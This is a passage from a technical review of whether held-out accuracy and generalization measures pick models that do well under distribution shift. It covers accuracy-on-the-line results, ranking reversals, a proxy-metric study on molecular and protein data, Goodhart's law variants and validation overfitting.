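| Rendered objects (pose estimation) | The same objects with other lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera-trap photographs, pretrained models | Photographs from new cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera-trap photographs, models trained from scratch | Photographs from new cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

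Models usually lost accuracy under the shift, but their held-out accuracy predicted their accuracy on the shifted data. On CIFAR-10.2, changing a model's settings, training it for longer or using between 1% and 80% of the training images changed both accuracies together, so the model stayed on the line relating the two. LeJeune and colleagues found a similar relation outside classification. Across six families of object detectors, the error in the position of the predicted boxes on one photograph collection rose roughly in line with the error on another.

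An $R^2$ of 0.99 doesn't imply a near-perfect ranking, because it partly reflects how widely the models differ. The standard deviation of the scatter around the line is $\sqrt{1-R^2}$ times that of the shifted accuracies, or a tenth when $R^2=0.99$. If the shifted accuracies had a standard deviation of 1 on the probit scale, a model with about 90% accuracy would typically lie nearly two percentage points off the line. Some of that scatter is sampling noise in the test sets, but two leading candidates half a point apart could still easily finish in either order on the shifted data.

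### Why the models might line up

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory. Suppose that two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, are equally common, and that the inputs in each class are normally distributed around $y\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every one of $d$ directions. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$. Its accuracy on the probit scale is

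$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{in}})=\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}.$$

The shift changes $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and changes $\sigma$ to $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{shift}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{in}})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

The last fraction is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the random direction, and its size is typically about $1/\sqrt d$. With 100,000 dimensions that is about 0.003, so every linear classifier lies almost exactly on a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. If $\alpha=0.7$ and $\gamma=1$, a classifier with 90% held-out accuracy falls to 81.5% on the shifted data, and one with 99% falls to 94.8%.

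The theory assumes that the shift's direction is unrelated to the models' weights. A reversed spurious feature violates this assumption because some models use that feature and others don't. Suppose there is one core and one spurious feature, with $\mu=(1,1)$ and $\sigma=1$, and the shift changes the mean to $(1,-1)$. A classifier that uses only the core feature is right 84% of the time on both datasets. One that weighs the two features equally is right 92% of the time in-distribution and 50% on shifted data. The theorem therefore explains why a line can appear when the shift is unrelated to what the models learned, but gives no reason to expect one otherwise.

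The theory also assumes that variance is equal in every direction, or at least that the shift scales all variances by the same factor. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 test images. The line explained 44% of the variation when they added the same amount of independent noise to every pixel, and 93% when the noise had the same covariance as the images. So the linear relationship can weaken even without a spurious feature.

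The lymph-node patches from the Dutch hospitals were a more serious exception. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored between about 50% and 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, and strong data augmentation only reduced it. Part of the cause may be that patches from the same slide resemble each other, so a large test set contains fewer independent examples than its size suggests. In a CIFAR-10 simulation, using near-duplicate images in the test set increased the scatter much more than using them in the training set.

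Pretraining on other data can also move models to a different line. Pretrained models and models trained from scratch fell on the same line for CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, but on separate lines for the camera-trap photographs. Held-out accuracy ranks the camera-trap models well within each group, but a team comparing models from both groups could choose the one with higher held-out accuracy and get lower accuracy at the new cameras.

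### Other patterns

Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) checked for the line on many more shifts in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They grouped 36 image datasets into ten tasks, which gave 172 pairs of a training dataset and a shifted dataset with the same labels. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks of nine architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet. The networks differed in augmentation, the number of training images and whether fine-tuning updated the whole network or only its last layer.

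On some pairs of datasets, such as clip art and sketches of the same objects, accuracy on the shifted data rose with held-out accuracy along a clear line, but this was not the typical result. On other pairs, the networks had nearly equal held-out accuracy, usually close to 100%, but very different accuracy on the shifted data. On some pairs, accuracy on the shifted data stayed near zero whatever the held-out accuracy, because nothing the networks had learned carried over. The remaining pairs showed no clear relationship between the two accuracies.

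Wenzel and colleagues found that the ranking of architectures looked largely random from one pair of datasets to the next. They argue that if the vertical lines appeared only because the held-out test was too easy, the same architectures should do best on every shifted dataset.

They never saw a falling line, so they still recommend choosing the model with the highest held-out accuracy. This picks a good model if the line rises, and does about as well as a random choice under the other three patterns. If the line fell, it would pick a model that does poorly on shifted data.

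Held-out accuracy also predicted shifted accuracy better than the other measures they tried, including calibration and resistance to adversarial attacks (small changes to an image designed to cause mistakes). Calibration error had a strong positive correlation with shifted accuracy on the camera-trap photographs but a strong negative one on the satellite images, so better calibration did not consistently indicate higher shifted accuracy. Accuracy on artificially corrupted images behaved much more like in-distribution accuracy than like accuracy on natural shifts, so results from corrupted-image benchmarks, such as the one by Nakai and colleagues, may not apply to a new hospital or camera.

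### When the candidates are tied

A vertical line is a sign of underspecification, which *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes. A task is underspecified when models with the same loss on the training data can behave differently on other data. For example, if shape and background had both predicted the animal correctly 90% of the time, a classifier could have used either one and had the same held-out accuracy.

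McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned copies of BERT on MNLI with different random seeds. According to Teney and colleagues, the copies had similar accuracy on MNLI but varied widely on HANS. The sentence pairs in HANS are designed so that simple rules fail, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another if both contain the same words. By that rule, "the nurse thanked the judge" would follow from "the judge thanked the nurse". If the rule gives wrong answers on few pairs in MNLI, a copy that uses it can score as well there as one that takes word order into account.

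In such a case, the small differences in held-out accuracy are mostly noise. With 10,000 held-out examples, an accuracy of 84% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. Picking the copy with the top score is then close to picking at random. This isn't harmful on average, but the chosen copy could do much better or much worse than another on shifted data, with no sign of this in the held-out results.

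### A search for falling lines

Teney and colleagues suspected that falling lines existed and that earlier studies had missed them because of the models those studies compared. Using the lymph-node patches again, they took ten copies of a 121-layer network that Koh and colleagues had trained with different seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each copy, from ten random starting points and for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data), which gave 1,000 classifiers.

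They also trained classifiers that were meant to differ from one another. For this they trained 24 last layers at once and added a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\sum_{x}\sum_{i<j}\nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h).$$

Here $h$ is the frozen network's features for image $x$, and $g_i(h)$ is the highest score classifier $i$ gives any class. The gradient $\nabla_h g_i$ shows which features affect that score. The product of two classifiers' gradients is large when they respond to the same features in the same way, so the penalty pushes them to use different features. Repeating this for every network, starting point and training length gave 24,000 more classifiers.

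When ordinary classifiers built on a single network differed in their number of training epochs, accuracy at the new hospital fell as held-out accuracy rose in nearly every case. Their held-out accuracies varied so little that some plots had to be enlarged to show the trend. The more diverse classifiers covered a wider range, which made the pattern clearer. Their accuracy at the new hospital first rose with held-out accuracy and then fell, so the best models for that hospital were not the best on held-out data.

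The diverse classifiers show that such models exist, but few teams would have them in a candidate pool. Teney and colleagues chose the penalty's settings because they gave a wide range of held-out accuracies. The ordinary classifiers are closer to what a team would compare. The evidence for them is a visible trend in plots, over small differences in held-out accuracy, and it concerns only the last layer. Nobody had applied the penalty to whole deep networks, because of the computation required.

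### How the choice of models hides the pattern

Teney and colleagues also showed how a study could miss the falling lines. They took the same ordinary classifiers, kept only those trained for ten epochs, and plotted all ten networks together. The points formed a vertical line like the ones in Wenzel and colleagues' study.

A study that compares networks only after the same number of epochs can miss a reversal that occurs during training. Suppose that after two, six and ten epochs, one network has held-out accuracies of 97.0, 97.2 and 97.4% and shifted accuracies of 80, 78 and 76%. A second network has the same held-out accuracies but shifted accuracies of 70, 68 and 66%. In both networks, shifted accuracy falls as held-out accuracy rises. If a study keeps only the ten-epoch models, both have a held-out accuracy of 97.4%, so the study cannot detect this pattern.

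Selecting models by held-out accuracy before the comparison causes a similar problem. Many studies tune each method on held-out data and report only its best model. In the earlier animal example, if the background indicates the right animal 30% of the time after the shift, classifiers with at least 89% in-distribution accuracy have shifted accuracies between 30 and 35%. A study that kept only those classifiers would omit the one that scores 80% on the shifted data, and a little noise could hide the remaining trend.

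Teney and colleagues cite the example of a benchmark by Lynch and colleagues, who tuned every method for held-out accuracy, found that all of them reached 98–99%, and reported no correlation with shifted accuracy. A correlation would be hard to detect across such a narrow range, and selecting models this way can hide a positive correlation as easily as a negative one.

Filtering cannot explain the lines Miller and colleagues found, since their pool included models trained on 1% of the data and checkpoints from every stage of training. But a very broad pool can also hide a reversal. Suppose the background still indicates the right animal 70% of the time on shifted data, so that as the four animal classifiers' in-distribution accuracy rises from 80 to 90%, their shifted accuracy falls from 80 to 70%. Now add forty poorly trained classifiers with distinct accuracies between 50 and 69%, each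 equally accurate on both datasets. The Kendall correlation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy is then 0.99, even though the ranking of the best four models is still reversed. Choosing the classifier with the highest held-out accuracy gives 70% accuracy on shifted data, while another classifier in the pool reaches 80%.

If accuracy on shifted data rises with held-out accuracy across a broad pool of models, that trend supports using held-out accuracy to discard weak models. Researchers need to look at the strong models alone to check whether held-out accuracy also ranks them correctly.

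### Five more datasets

Teney and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in five other datasets, which they picked from the literature without knowing what pattern to expect. This time they used only standard training methods, with ten seeds for each, and recorded both accuracies after every epoch.

| Task | Shifted data or group | Relation between the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting research abstracts into 172 subjects | Another period | Clear trade-off, within and between methods |
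| Telling two types of bird apart | Backgrounds paired with the opposite type | Clear trade-off |
| Detecting toxic comments | The worst-served group | Trade-off after fine-tuning the whole network, hardly any with only the last layer |
| Classifying school portraits as male or female | Another period | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off among the best models |
| Predicting readmission to hospital | Another period | Mostly rising |

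They count the first four as inverse patterns "to different extent", but only the first two are clear. The bird dataset is artificial, and its designers reversed the link between bird and background. For the comments, the target is accuracy in the worst group, which can fall while average accuracy rises. The abstracts are therefore the strongest evidence of the five that a reversal can happen under an ordinary change in the data. The portraits matter because the trade-off appeared among the models that a team would be choosing between.

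### Do the benchmarks test for spurious features?

Falling lines may also be rare because the usual benchmarks seldom contain the shifts that cause them. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious features, and shows that the rising line disappears when those conditions hold. According to an earlier workshop paper from the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), the main condition is that the link between the label and the features that do not cause it either reverses or becomes much noisier in the shifted data.

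Salaudeen and colleagues then audited the leading benchmarks and found that most still showed the rising line. They conclude that these benchmarks cannot test whether a training method protects against spurious features. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives an example of the danger. A model meant to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. It would score well on held-out images of treated patients but could miss the condition in a patient not yet treated.

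The audit weakens the case for choosing models by held-out accuracy less than it first appears to. Many of the audited datasets record real changes of hospital, camera or location. If the line rises on one of these datasets, held-out accuracy ranked models well under that change, even if the dataset is a poor test of protection against spurious features. The advice to prefer benchmarks without a rising line also needs care, because a missing line does not prove that spurious features are the cause. On CIFAR-10, simple pixel noise also disrupted the line.

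### Averages that hide reversals

Shifted accuracy can rise with held-out accuracy across a whole test set but fall on part of it. Kaplun and colleagues had earlier found a set of CIFAR images on which classifiers did worse as their ordinary accuracy improved. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such subsets systematically. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset and recorded which shifted examples each model got right. They then used an optimizer to search for a subset of a given size on which shifted accuracy had the lowest Pearson correlation with held-out accuracy. Pearson correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line. They tested each subset on models not used to find it.

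The table gives the largest subset in which the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

| Shifted data | Examples | Largest subset with a reversal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Lymph-node patches, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Photographs from another collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
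| Lymph-node patches, fourth hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Camera-trap photographs from a new place | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The most surprising case is the X-rays, where the correlation between held-out and shifted accuracy was 0.86 across the full shifted set but −0.60 on 77% of it. For both to be true, models with higher held-out accuracy must do much better on the remaining 23%. For example, if each additional point of held-out accuracy comes with a one-point gain on the full shifted set but a 0.2-point loss on the large subset, it must come with a gain of about five points on the rest. The correlation does not show how much accuracy these models lose on the large subset, which could be small.

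The same subset reversed the ranking of models that the optimizer had never used. This is stronger evidence than a large subset that reverses the ranking of only two models, which would not be remarkable. If one model is right on 90% of the examples and the other on 85%, removing just over 5% of the examples, all ones that only the better model gets right, is usually enough to put the weaker model ahead. The effect weakened but remained when the models used to find the subset and those used to test it came from different architecture families. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the examples that models most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero, so the subsets are not just collections of hard or mislabelled images.

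It is less clear what the subsets contain. In the X-ray subset, 68% of images were labeled with certain pleural conditions (which affect the lining of the lungs), compared with 61% in the full set. The difference is real but too small to define a group of patients. Other AI models gave inconsistent descriptions of the image subsets. A hospital might have patients who resemble the subset closely enough for the ranking to reverse, but Salaudeen and colleagues did not find such a hospital. Their result shows that the average can be good even when there is a reversal for many individual cases, which matters most to a team that has to serve every group well.

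### How common are reversals?

Wenzel and colleagues studied 172 pairs of datasets and found none in which models with higher held-out accuracy tended to have lower accuracy on shifted data. Teney and colleagues report this inverse pattern in five of the six datasets they studied. These results are compatible because the studies compared different sets of models. Wenzel and colleagues compared many architectures and training settings at once, so differences in overall ability matter most. Teney and colleagues' comparisons include some between stages of training and between closely related models. These models have similar overall ability, so their reliance on particular features can matter more.

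Complete reversals seem to be rare on existing image benchmarks when comparing a broad pool of models by average accuracy. They are probably more common among the leading models, or among checkpoints from one training run, but six datasets are too few to give a rate. Teney and colleagues themselves say that the frequency is hard to estimate. Even a precise count would not carry over directly to deployment, because benchmarks are not a random sample of the places where people deploy models.

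Reversals may occur only under strong shifts, and most shifts in practice may be mild. This is how Mania and Sra explain the cases where accuracy on shifted data rises with held-out accuracy. Their account requires that new examples are about as likely before the shift as after it, and that a more accurate model rarely fails where a less accurate one succeeds. Results that Teney and colleagues collected from other papers fit this view. In one set of experiments, accuracy on shifted data fell as held-out accuracy rose on three language-inference tests with severe shifts, but the two rose together on question-answering tests with milder shifts.

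But the reply is circular if "strong" just means "strong enough to reverse the ranking". The change of hospital in the lymph-node data left some models with about 95% accuracy, so it did not make the task impossible, yet it still produced falling lines. Whether the ranking holds depends on how far the shift changes the features on which the candidate models differ. Even without labelled data from the new hospital, a team may know something about this in advance, for instance that chest tubes appear mainly in images of treated patients. It can then compare the models on held-out X-rays of patients without tubes.

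## Does a measure that correlates with generalization pick better models?

A model's error on new data is its training error plus its generalization gap, so the model with the smaller gap can still make more errors. Suppose model A gets 1% of its training examples wrong and has a gap of 9 percentage points, while model B gets 8% wrong and has a gap of 4 points. A measure that predicted the gap perfectly would rank B above A, but A would get 10% of new cases wrong and B would get 12% wrong.

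The team would have to add each model's training error to its predicted gap. A better measure of the gap would not help, because this one is already perfect. Adding training error matters most when some candidates have barely learned anything, because a model that gives the same answer to every input can have a gap of almost zero.

Most of the evidence so far consists of correlations. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) instead used each measure to choose a model and then checked how well that model did on shifted data.

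### Choosing models of molecules and proteins

They used five biological datasets. Two record how easily small molecules pass through a layer of cells and how readily they dissolve in fat (lipophilicity), respectively. Two others record how well variants of a protein work, and the last records how cancer cells respond to drugs. Depending on the dataset, the shifted data contained molecules with unfamiliar chemical skeletons, amylase enzymes with mutations in other positions, protein variants that worked better than any in the training data, or drugs that were absent from training.

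For each task, Nagarsekar and colleagues trained a pool of 48 small networks that differed in learning rate, weight decay, dropout, width and depth. They repeated this 20 or 30 times with a new pool each time. Within each pool, they compared the model with the lowest validation loss, the one with the lowest $\lambda_{\max}$ (the largest curvature), and the one with the lowest value of a new activation measure. This measure is the mean squared output of the network's hidden units, averaged over layers, for the batch of training examples where it is highest. It takes much less computation than curvature.

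They also calculated what they call rank transfer, the Spearman correlation between the candidates' validation losses and their losses on shifted data. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 to +1, like Kendall's. Rank transfer was between 0.44 and 0.77 for the molecular tasks but close to zero for the proteins. The table gives the chosen models' median squared error on shifted data for four tasks. The researchers first removed networks that had mostly stopped responding to their inputs.

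| Shifted data | Rank transfer | Lowest validation loss | Lowest activation measure | Lowest curvature | Random choice | Best in pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipophilicity, new skeletons | 0.72 | 0.495 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.535 | 0.477 |
| Drug response, new drugs | 0.19 | 0.709 | 0.726 | 0.705 | 0.730 | 0.667 |
| Amylase, other positions | 0.01 | 2.58 | 2.12 | 2.38 | 2.51 | 1.47 |
| Protein core, fitter variants | −0.10 | 22.9 | 22.8 | 25.3 | 23.0 | 20.6 |

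On the lipophilicity task, choosing by validation loss gave about 69% of the possible improvement over picking a model at random from the pool. On the protein core it gave about 5%, although much better models were available. Measures of the trained network did not become more useful as validation became less reliable, contrary to what Nagarsekar and colleagues had expected. The activation measure roughly matched validation loss on the molecular tasks, where validation already worked, and gave no dependable improvement elsewhere.

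One check on the drug-response data confirmed that harder test data need not disturb the ranking. When the researchers moved examples that every network found difficult into the shifted set, rank transfer rose from 0.19 to 0.83 in one repetition and 0.71 in another. In another check, they made an artificial shift in the molecular data steadily more severe. Rank transfer fell, from 0.74 to 0.64 for lipophilicity, but they found no severity beyond which the activation measure reliably did better than validation loss.

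### Why the choices went wrong

On the protein core, the shift changed which kind of network was best. The training and validation data contained only variants with below-median fitness (a score for how well the protein works), and every variant in the shifted data was fitter than any of them. Compared with the network with the lowest validation loss, the best network for the shifted data typically had twice the learning rate, four times the width and less dropout. These differences were consistent across the 30 pools, so they were not just noise in the validation set.

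Sharper networks also did better on this task. Among networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, the correlation between $\lambda_{\max}$ and loss on the shifted proteins was −0.76, compared with −0.05 on the lipophilicity task. Choosing the flattest network gave a worse result than choosing by validation loss in 27 of the 30 pools. Differences in learning rate, which Andriushchenko and colleagues had suggested might explain reversals like this, do not seem to explain this one. Across the whole pools, the correlation between $\lambda_{\max}$ and the shifted gap was −0.19, and it strengthened to −0.48 after Nagarsekar and colleagues controlled for learning rate, width and depth.

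The activation measure has a theoretical link to flatness, but that link does not guarantee a correct ranking. If a network with one output multiplies its last hidden activations $a_i$ by weights $w$ and trains on squared error over $m$ examples, the Hessian with respect to those weights satisfies

$$H=\frac1m\sum_i a_ia_i^\top,\qquad \|H\|_F\le\frac1m\sum_i\|a_i\|^2,$$

where $\|H\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Small activations therefore guarantee low curvature in the last layer. But suppose that one network has activations $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ on two training examples, while another has $(0.9,0)$ on both. The average squared length is 1 for the first network and 0.81 for the second, but $\|H\|_F$ is 0.71 for the first and 0.81 for the second. The bound holds for both networks, and ranking them by activations still puts them in the wrong order. The measure in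 the experiments also averages over layers and divides by their width, and the bound covers neither step.

After controlling for learning rate and architecture, Nagarsekar and colleagues found that the activation measure correlated positively with the gap on every molecular task, between 0.16 and 0.35. On the protein core the correlation was −0.30, so choosing the model with the lowest value there tends to favor a larger gap.

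### A win from networks that had stopped working

The activation measure had one clear success. In the original amylase pools, before any networks were removed, choosing networks by this measure gave a lower squared error than choosing by validation loss in all 20 repetitions. The median reduction in error was 1.39, from about 2.5.

The chosen networks had collapsed. In a typical one, 99.8% of the hidden units output zero for every training example the researchers checked, so the network predicted practically the same value for every protein. Its squared error, 1.145, matched that of always predicting the training average, and almost no network could do better under this shift. The improvement in squared error is therefore real, but a network that gives practically the same prediction for every variant does not help a laboratory choose which ones to make.

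Collapse lowers both measures. When the hidden units are inactive, the activation measure is close to zero, and the curvature of the squared error, $\lambda_{\max}$, falls to its minimum of 2, which comes from the constant that every network adds to its output. Choosing the network with the lowest $\lambda_{\max}$ gave a constant predictor in all 20 amylase pools, and choosing the one with the lowest activation measure did so in 80% of them.

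When Nagarsekar and colleagues excluded networks with more than half their units inactive, the improvement shrank to 0.36 and was no longer statistically significant. They chose this rule after seeing the result, and it left a median of only 11 of the 48 candidates. Removing only the constant predictors was not enough, because the lowest score then belonged to networks with about 96% of their units inactive. Their networks had no normalization layers, which makes inactive units more common, so this exact failure may be rarer in other architectures. But it is easy to check for, and researchers should do so with any measure that favours low activity or low complexity.

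Another reason for caution is that the simplest baseline, choosing the network with the fewest parameters, gave lower error than validation loss in 18 pools on the protein core and higher error in 2. Size does not explain this, because the best networks were wide and validation loss tended to favour the same small width as the baseline. Several networks in a pool often tied for smallest, and the baseline took the first, so its learning rate and dropout were effectively random. They happened to be closer to the best settings than the ones validation loss favoured.

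### Adding the measure to validation loss

A more cautious team might keep validation loss and add the activation measure as a second criterion. Nagarsekar and colleagues tested this by ranking the 48 candidates on each criterion, adding the two ranks and choosing the candidate with the lowest sum. The table shows how often this combined rule gave lower, higher or equal error compared with validation loss alone.

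| Shifted data | All networks: better, worse, tied | Median change in error | Inactive networks removed: better, worse, tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipophilicity, new skeletons | 11, 2, 7 | −0.0005 | 10, 1, 9 |
| Cell permeability, new skeletons | 7, 3, 10 | 0 | 7, 3, 10 |
| Amylase, other positions | 13, 2, 5 | −0.39 | 8, 2, 10 |
| Protein core, fitter variants | 5, 22, 3 | +0.73 | 5, 20, 5 |

With all networks included, the first three rows show statistically significant improvements and the last shows a significant harm. After inactive networks are removed, only the lipophilicity improvement and the protein-core harm remain significant. The lipophilicity improvement is only about 0.1% of the error, whereas the protein-core harm is about 3%. So the combined rule did the most harm on the task where rank transfer was lowest and a second criterion would have been most useful.

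Combining two criteria can even be worse than using either one alone. With inactive networks removed, the median error on the protein core was 22.9 for validation loss, 22.8 for the activation measure and 23.5 for their combination, while random choice gave 23.0. Adding ranks favours networks that do fairly well on both criteria, and these may not include either criterion's top-ranked networks. It also weights both criteria equally, however reliable they are, and other ways of combining them might do better.

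The arithmetic of models A and B suggests that a gap measure may work better when combined with training loss. Nagarsekar and colleagues tried a version of this, again by adding ranks, in a setting with no validation data. It lowered the median error on all four tasks compared with choosing by training loss alone. The error fell from 0.543 to 0.507 for lipophilicity, but only from 22.87 to 22.84 on the protein core. They did not test whether these differences were significant. Still, this is the best sign in the study that the activation measure contains some useful information.

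The results come from small networks with fixed chemical and protein features and may not carry over to large pretrained models. On the lipophilicity data, the chosen networks had an average error of 0.66, compared with 0.46 for the best published model. This gap matters less in a study of selection, because every pool contained better and worse candidates that a good criterion could tell apart.

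### Searching through more candidates

Nagarsekar and colleagues also let an optimizer use the criteria to choose which settings to try next. Extending this search from 8 candidates to 48 improved results on shifted data where rank transfer was high, but not on the protein core. A simple model shows why a longer search can help or harm.

Let $M$ be the proxy and $G$ the performance on shifted data, with higher values better for both. Rescale each so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across possible candidates. If they are jointly normal with correlation $r$, then

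$$G=rM+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z,$$

where $Z$ has a mean of zero and is independent of $M$. Choosing the candidate with the highest $M$ reveals nothing about $Z$, so with $K$ independent candidates the expected performance of the chosen one is

$$\mathbb E[G_{\text{chosen}}]=r\,\mathbb E[\max(M_1,\dots,M_K)].$$

| Candidates | Expected highest proxy value | Expected performance, $r=0.5$ | Expected performance, $r=-0.3$ |
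|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | −0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | −0.97 |

For example, suppose candidates average 80% accuracy on shifted data with a standard deviation of 2 points. At $r=0.5$, the expected accuracy of the chosen model rises from 81.5% with 10 candidates to 82.5% with 100. At $r=-0.3$, it falls from 79.1% to 78.5%. The team sees the proxy's best value rise from 1.54 to 2.51 whatever $r$ is.

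The gap between the chosen model and the best available one also grows with the number of candidates. The first figure in each row is the expected performance of the best of $K$ candidates, so at $r=0.5$ the chosen model falls short by 0.77 with 10 candidates and by 1.25 with 100. The larger search still helps, because the chosen model itself is better. These effects grow slowly, roughly with $\sqrt{2\ln K}$, so going from 10 to 1,000 candidates only about doubles the gain or the harm.

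### How this relates to Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark in 1975 about statistical regularities in monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that people often group under this name.

The regressional kind occurs with any imperfect proxy. A candidate with a very high score probably performs well and was also somewhat lucky, so its performance tends to be less impressive than its score. This need not make selection harmful, as the normal model with $r=0.5$ shows.

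In the extremal kind, selection reaches candidates for which the usual relationship no longer holds. The amylase networks are an example. Across all the tasks, the activation measure had a median of 0.015 for ordinary networks and 0.00002 for constant predictors. Among ordinary networks, a lower value may indicate a smaller gap, but the lowest values come from constant predictors, which no longer respond to their inputs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between the regressional and extremal kinds to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

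The causal kind requires someone to change the measure's value, not just select models by it. For example, shrinking a support vector machine's weight vector after training lowers the norm without changing any prediction. The adversarial kind requires another agent that exploits the measure for its own ends, which does not happen when a team picks from a fixed pool of models.

The harm from selecting hard on a proxy depends on how often the proxy is extremely wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as $M=G+\xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the discrepancy. In one of their examples, $G$ lies between 0 and 1 and $\xi$ has an exponential distribution. Beyond a certain threshold, raising $M$ has no effect on the expected value of $G$, so extra selection neither helps nor hurts. If the discrepancy instead follows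 a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, extreme errors are more common, and $M$ and $G$ can be negatively correlated among the top candidates even though they are positively correlated overall.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the discrepancy to depend on the goal. When the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the correlation between $M$ and $G$ among candidates above a threshold falls towards zero as the threshold rises, but the expected value of $G$ keeps rising. They call this benign. In another example, the discrepancy is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the goal is small. The expected goal among candidates with $M>m$ is then approximately

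$$\mathbb E[G\mid M>m]\approx\left(\frac{\eta}{m}\right)^{b-1}$$

for large $m$, where $\eta$ and $b$ set the scale and shape of the discrepancy. With $b=3$, doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter. Both papers describe limits as selection becomes extreme, so they don't show whether a pool of 48 networks is large enough for the problem to appear.

A reversal caused by a data shift is different from Goodhart's law. If $r=-0.3$ across the whole pool, then for two randomly chosen candidates, the one with the higher proxy score is more often than not the worse model, even before anyone searches for a high score. Searching then increases the expected harm. A team with some labelled shifted data could tell the cases apart by calculating the correlation for all its candidates and then for the few with the highest proxy scores. A negative correlation in both groups suggests that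 the shift is the cause. If the correlation is positive overall and disappears only among the top scorers, selection is the more likely cause.

### Overfitting the validation set

Selection can also go wrong when the data have not shifted. A validation set is a finite sample, so a model's score on it is partly due to luck, and the more settings a team tries, the more of the best score is likely to be due to luck. This fits El-Mhamdi and Hoang's view of overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law.

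Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed the effect on an artificial problem where they could calculate the true error. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 examples and tuned a kernel classifier on each by fourfold cross-validation, which trains on three quarters of the data, tests on the remaining quarter, and repeats this for each quarter. The cross-validation error fell throughout the tuning, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, as the tuning began to fit chance features of the sample.

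Cawley and Talbot found the same problem in real data. On a set of heart-disease records with 170 training examples, they compared a classifier that uses one similarity scale for all 13 features with one that uses a separate scale for each. The more flexible classifier had a better cross-validation score, 37.0 against 42.6 (lower is better), but a higher test error, 22.8% against 16.7%. It had more settings to tune, which gave it more ways to fit the noise. They argue that low variance is at least as important as being right on average in a criterion for choosing models, because a constant bias leaves the ranking unchanged.

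The effect is usually mild. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed tuning runs from seven earlier studies, excluding the roughly 38.5% in which tuning had hardly improved test performance. In about 60% of the remaining runs, the final choice did at least as well on test data as every configuration that had led earlier in the run. In about 10%, it did worse than the first or default configuration. Larger datasets and repeated cross-validation made the problem less common and less severe.

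Pintelas and Livieris (2026), in *GeNeX*, derive a limit on how much the best validation score can overstate performance. With $N$ models each checked $q$ times, the lowest validation loss is on average at most $s\sqrt{2\ln(Nq)}$ below the best true loss, where $s$ describes the size of the noise. For 100 models with 100 checks each, this is about $4.3s$. The inequality gives only a maximum, although they describe it as a minimum rate of growth. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because successive checks of one model give similar scores. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) adds that the bias builds up mainly while the candidates are close together and becomes negligible once one is clearly ahead.

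Pintelas and Livieris use "validation overfitting" for the effects of both noise and data shift, but the two need different remedies. Suppose that the candidates' true in-distribution accuracies have standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ with their accuracies on shifted data. If validation adds independent noise with standard deviation $s$, the correlation between validation score and shifted accuracy is

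$$r=\rho\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}}.$$

More validation data reduces $s$ and moves the fraction towards 1, but it doesn't change $\rho$. For models that are about 90% accurate, $s$ is roughly 1 percentage point with 1,000 validation examples and 0.5 with 4,000. The table shows the expected gain, in percentage points, from picking the candidate with the highest validation accuracy out of 100 instead of picking one at random. The gains are calculated using normal distributions and a standard deviation of 1 point for both true accuracies.

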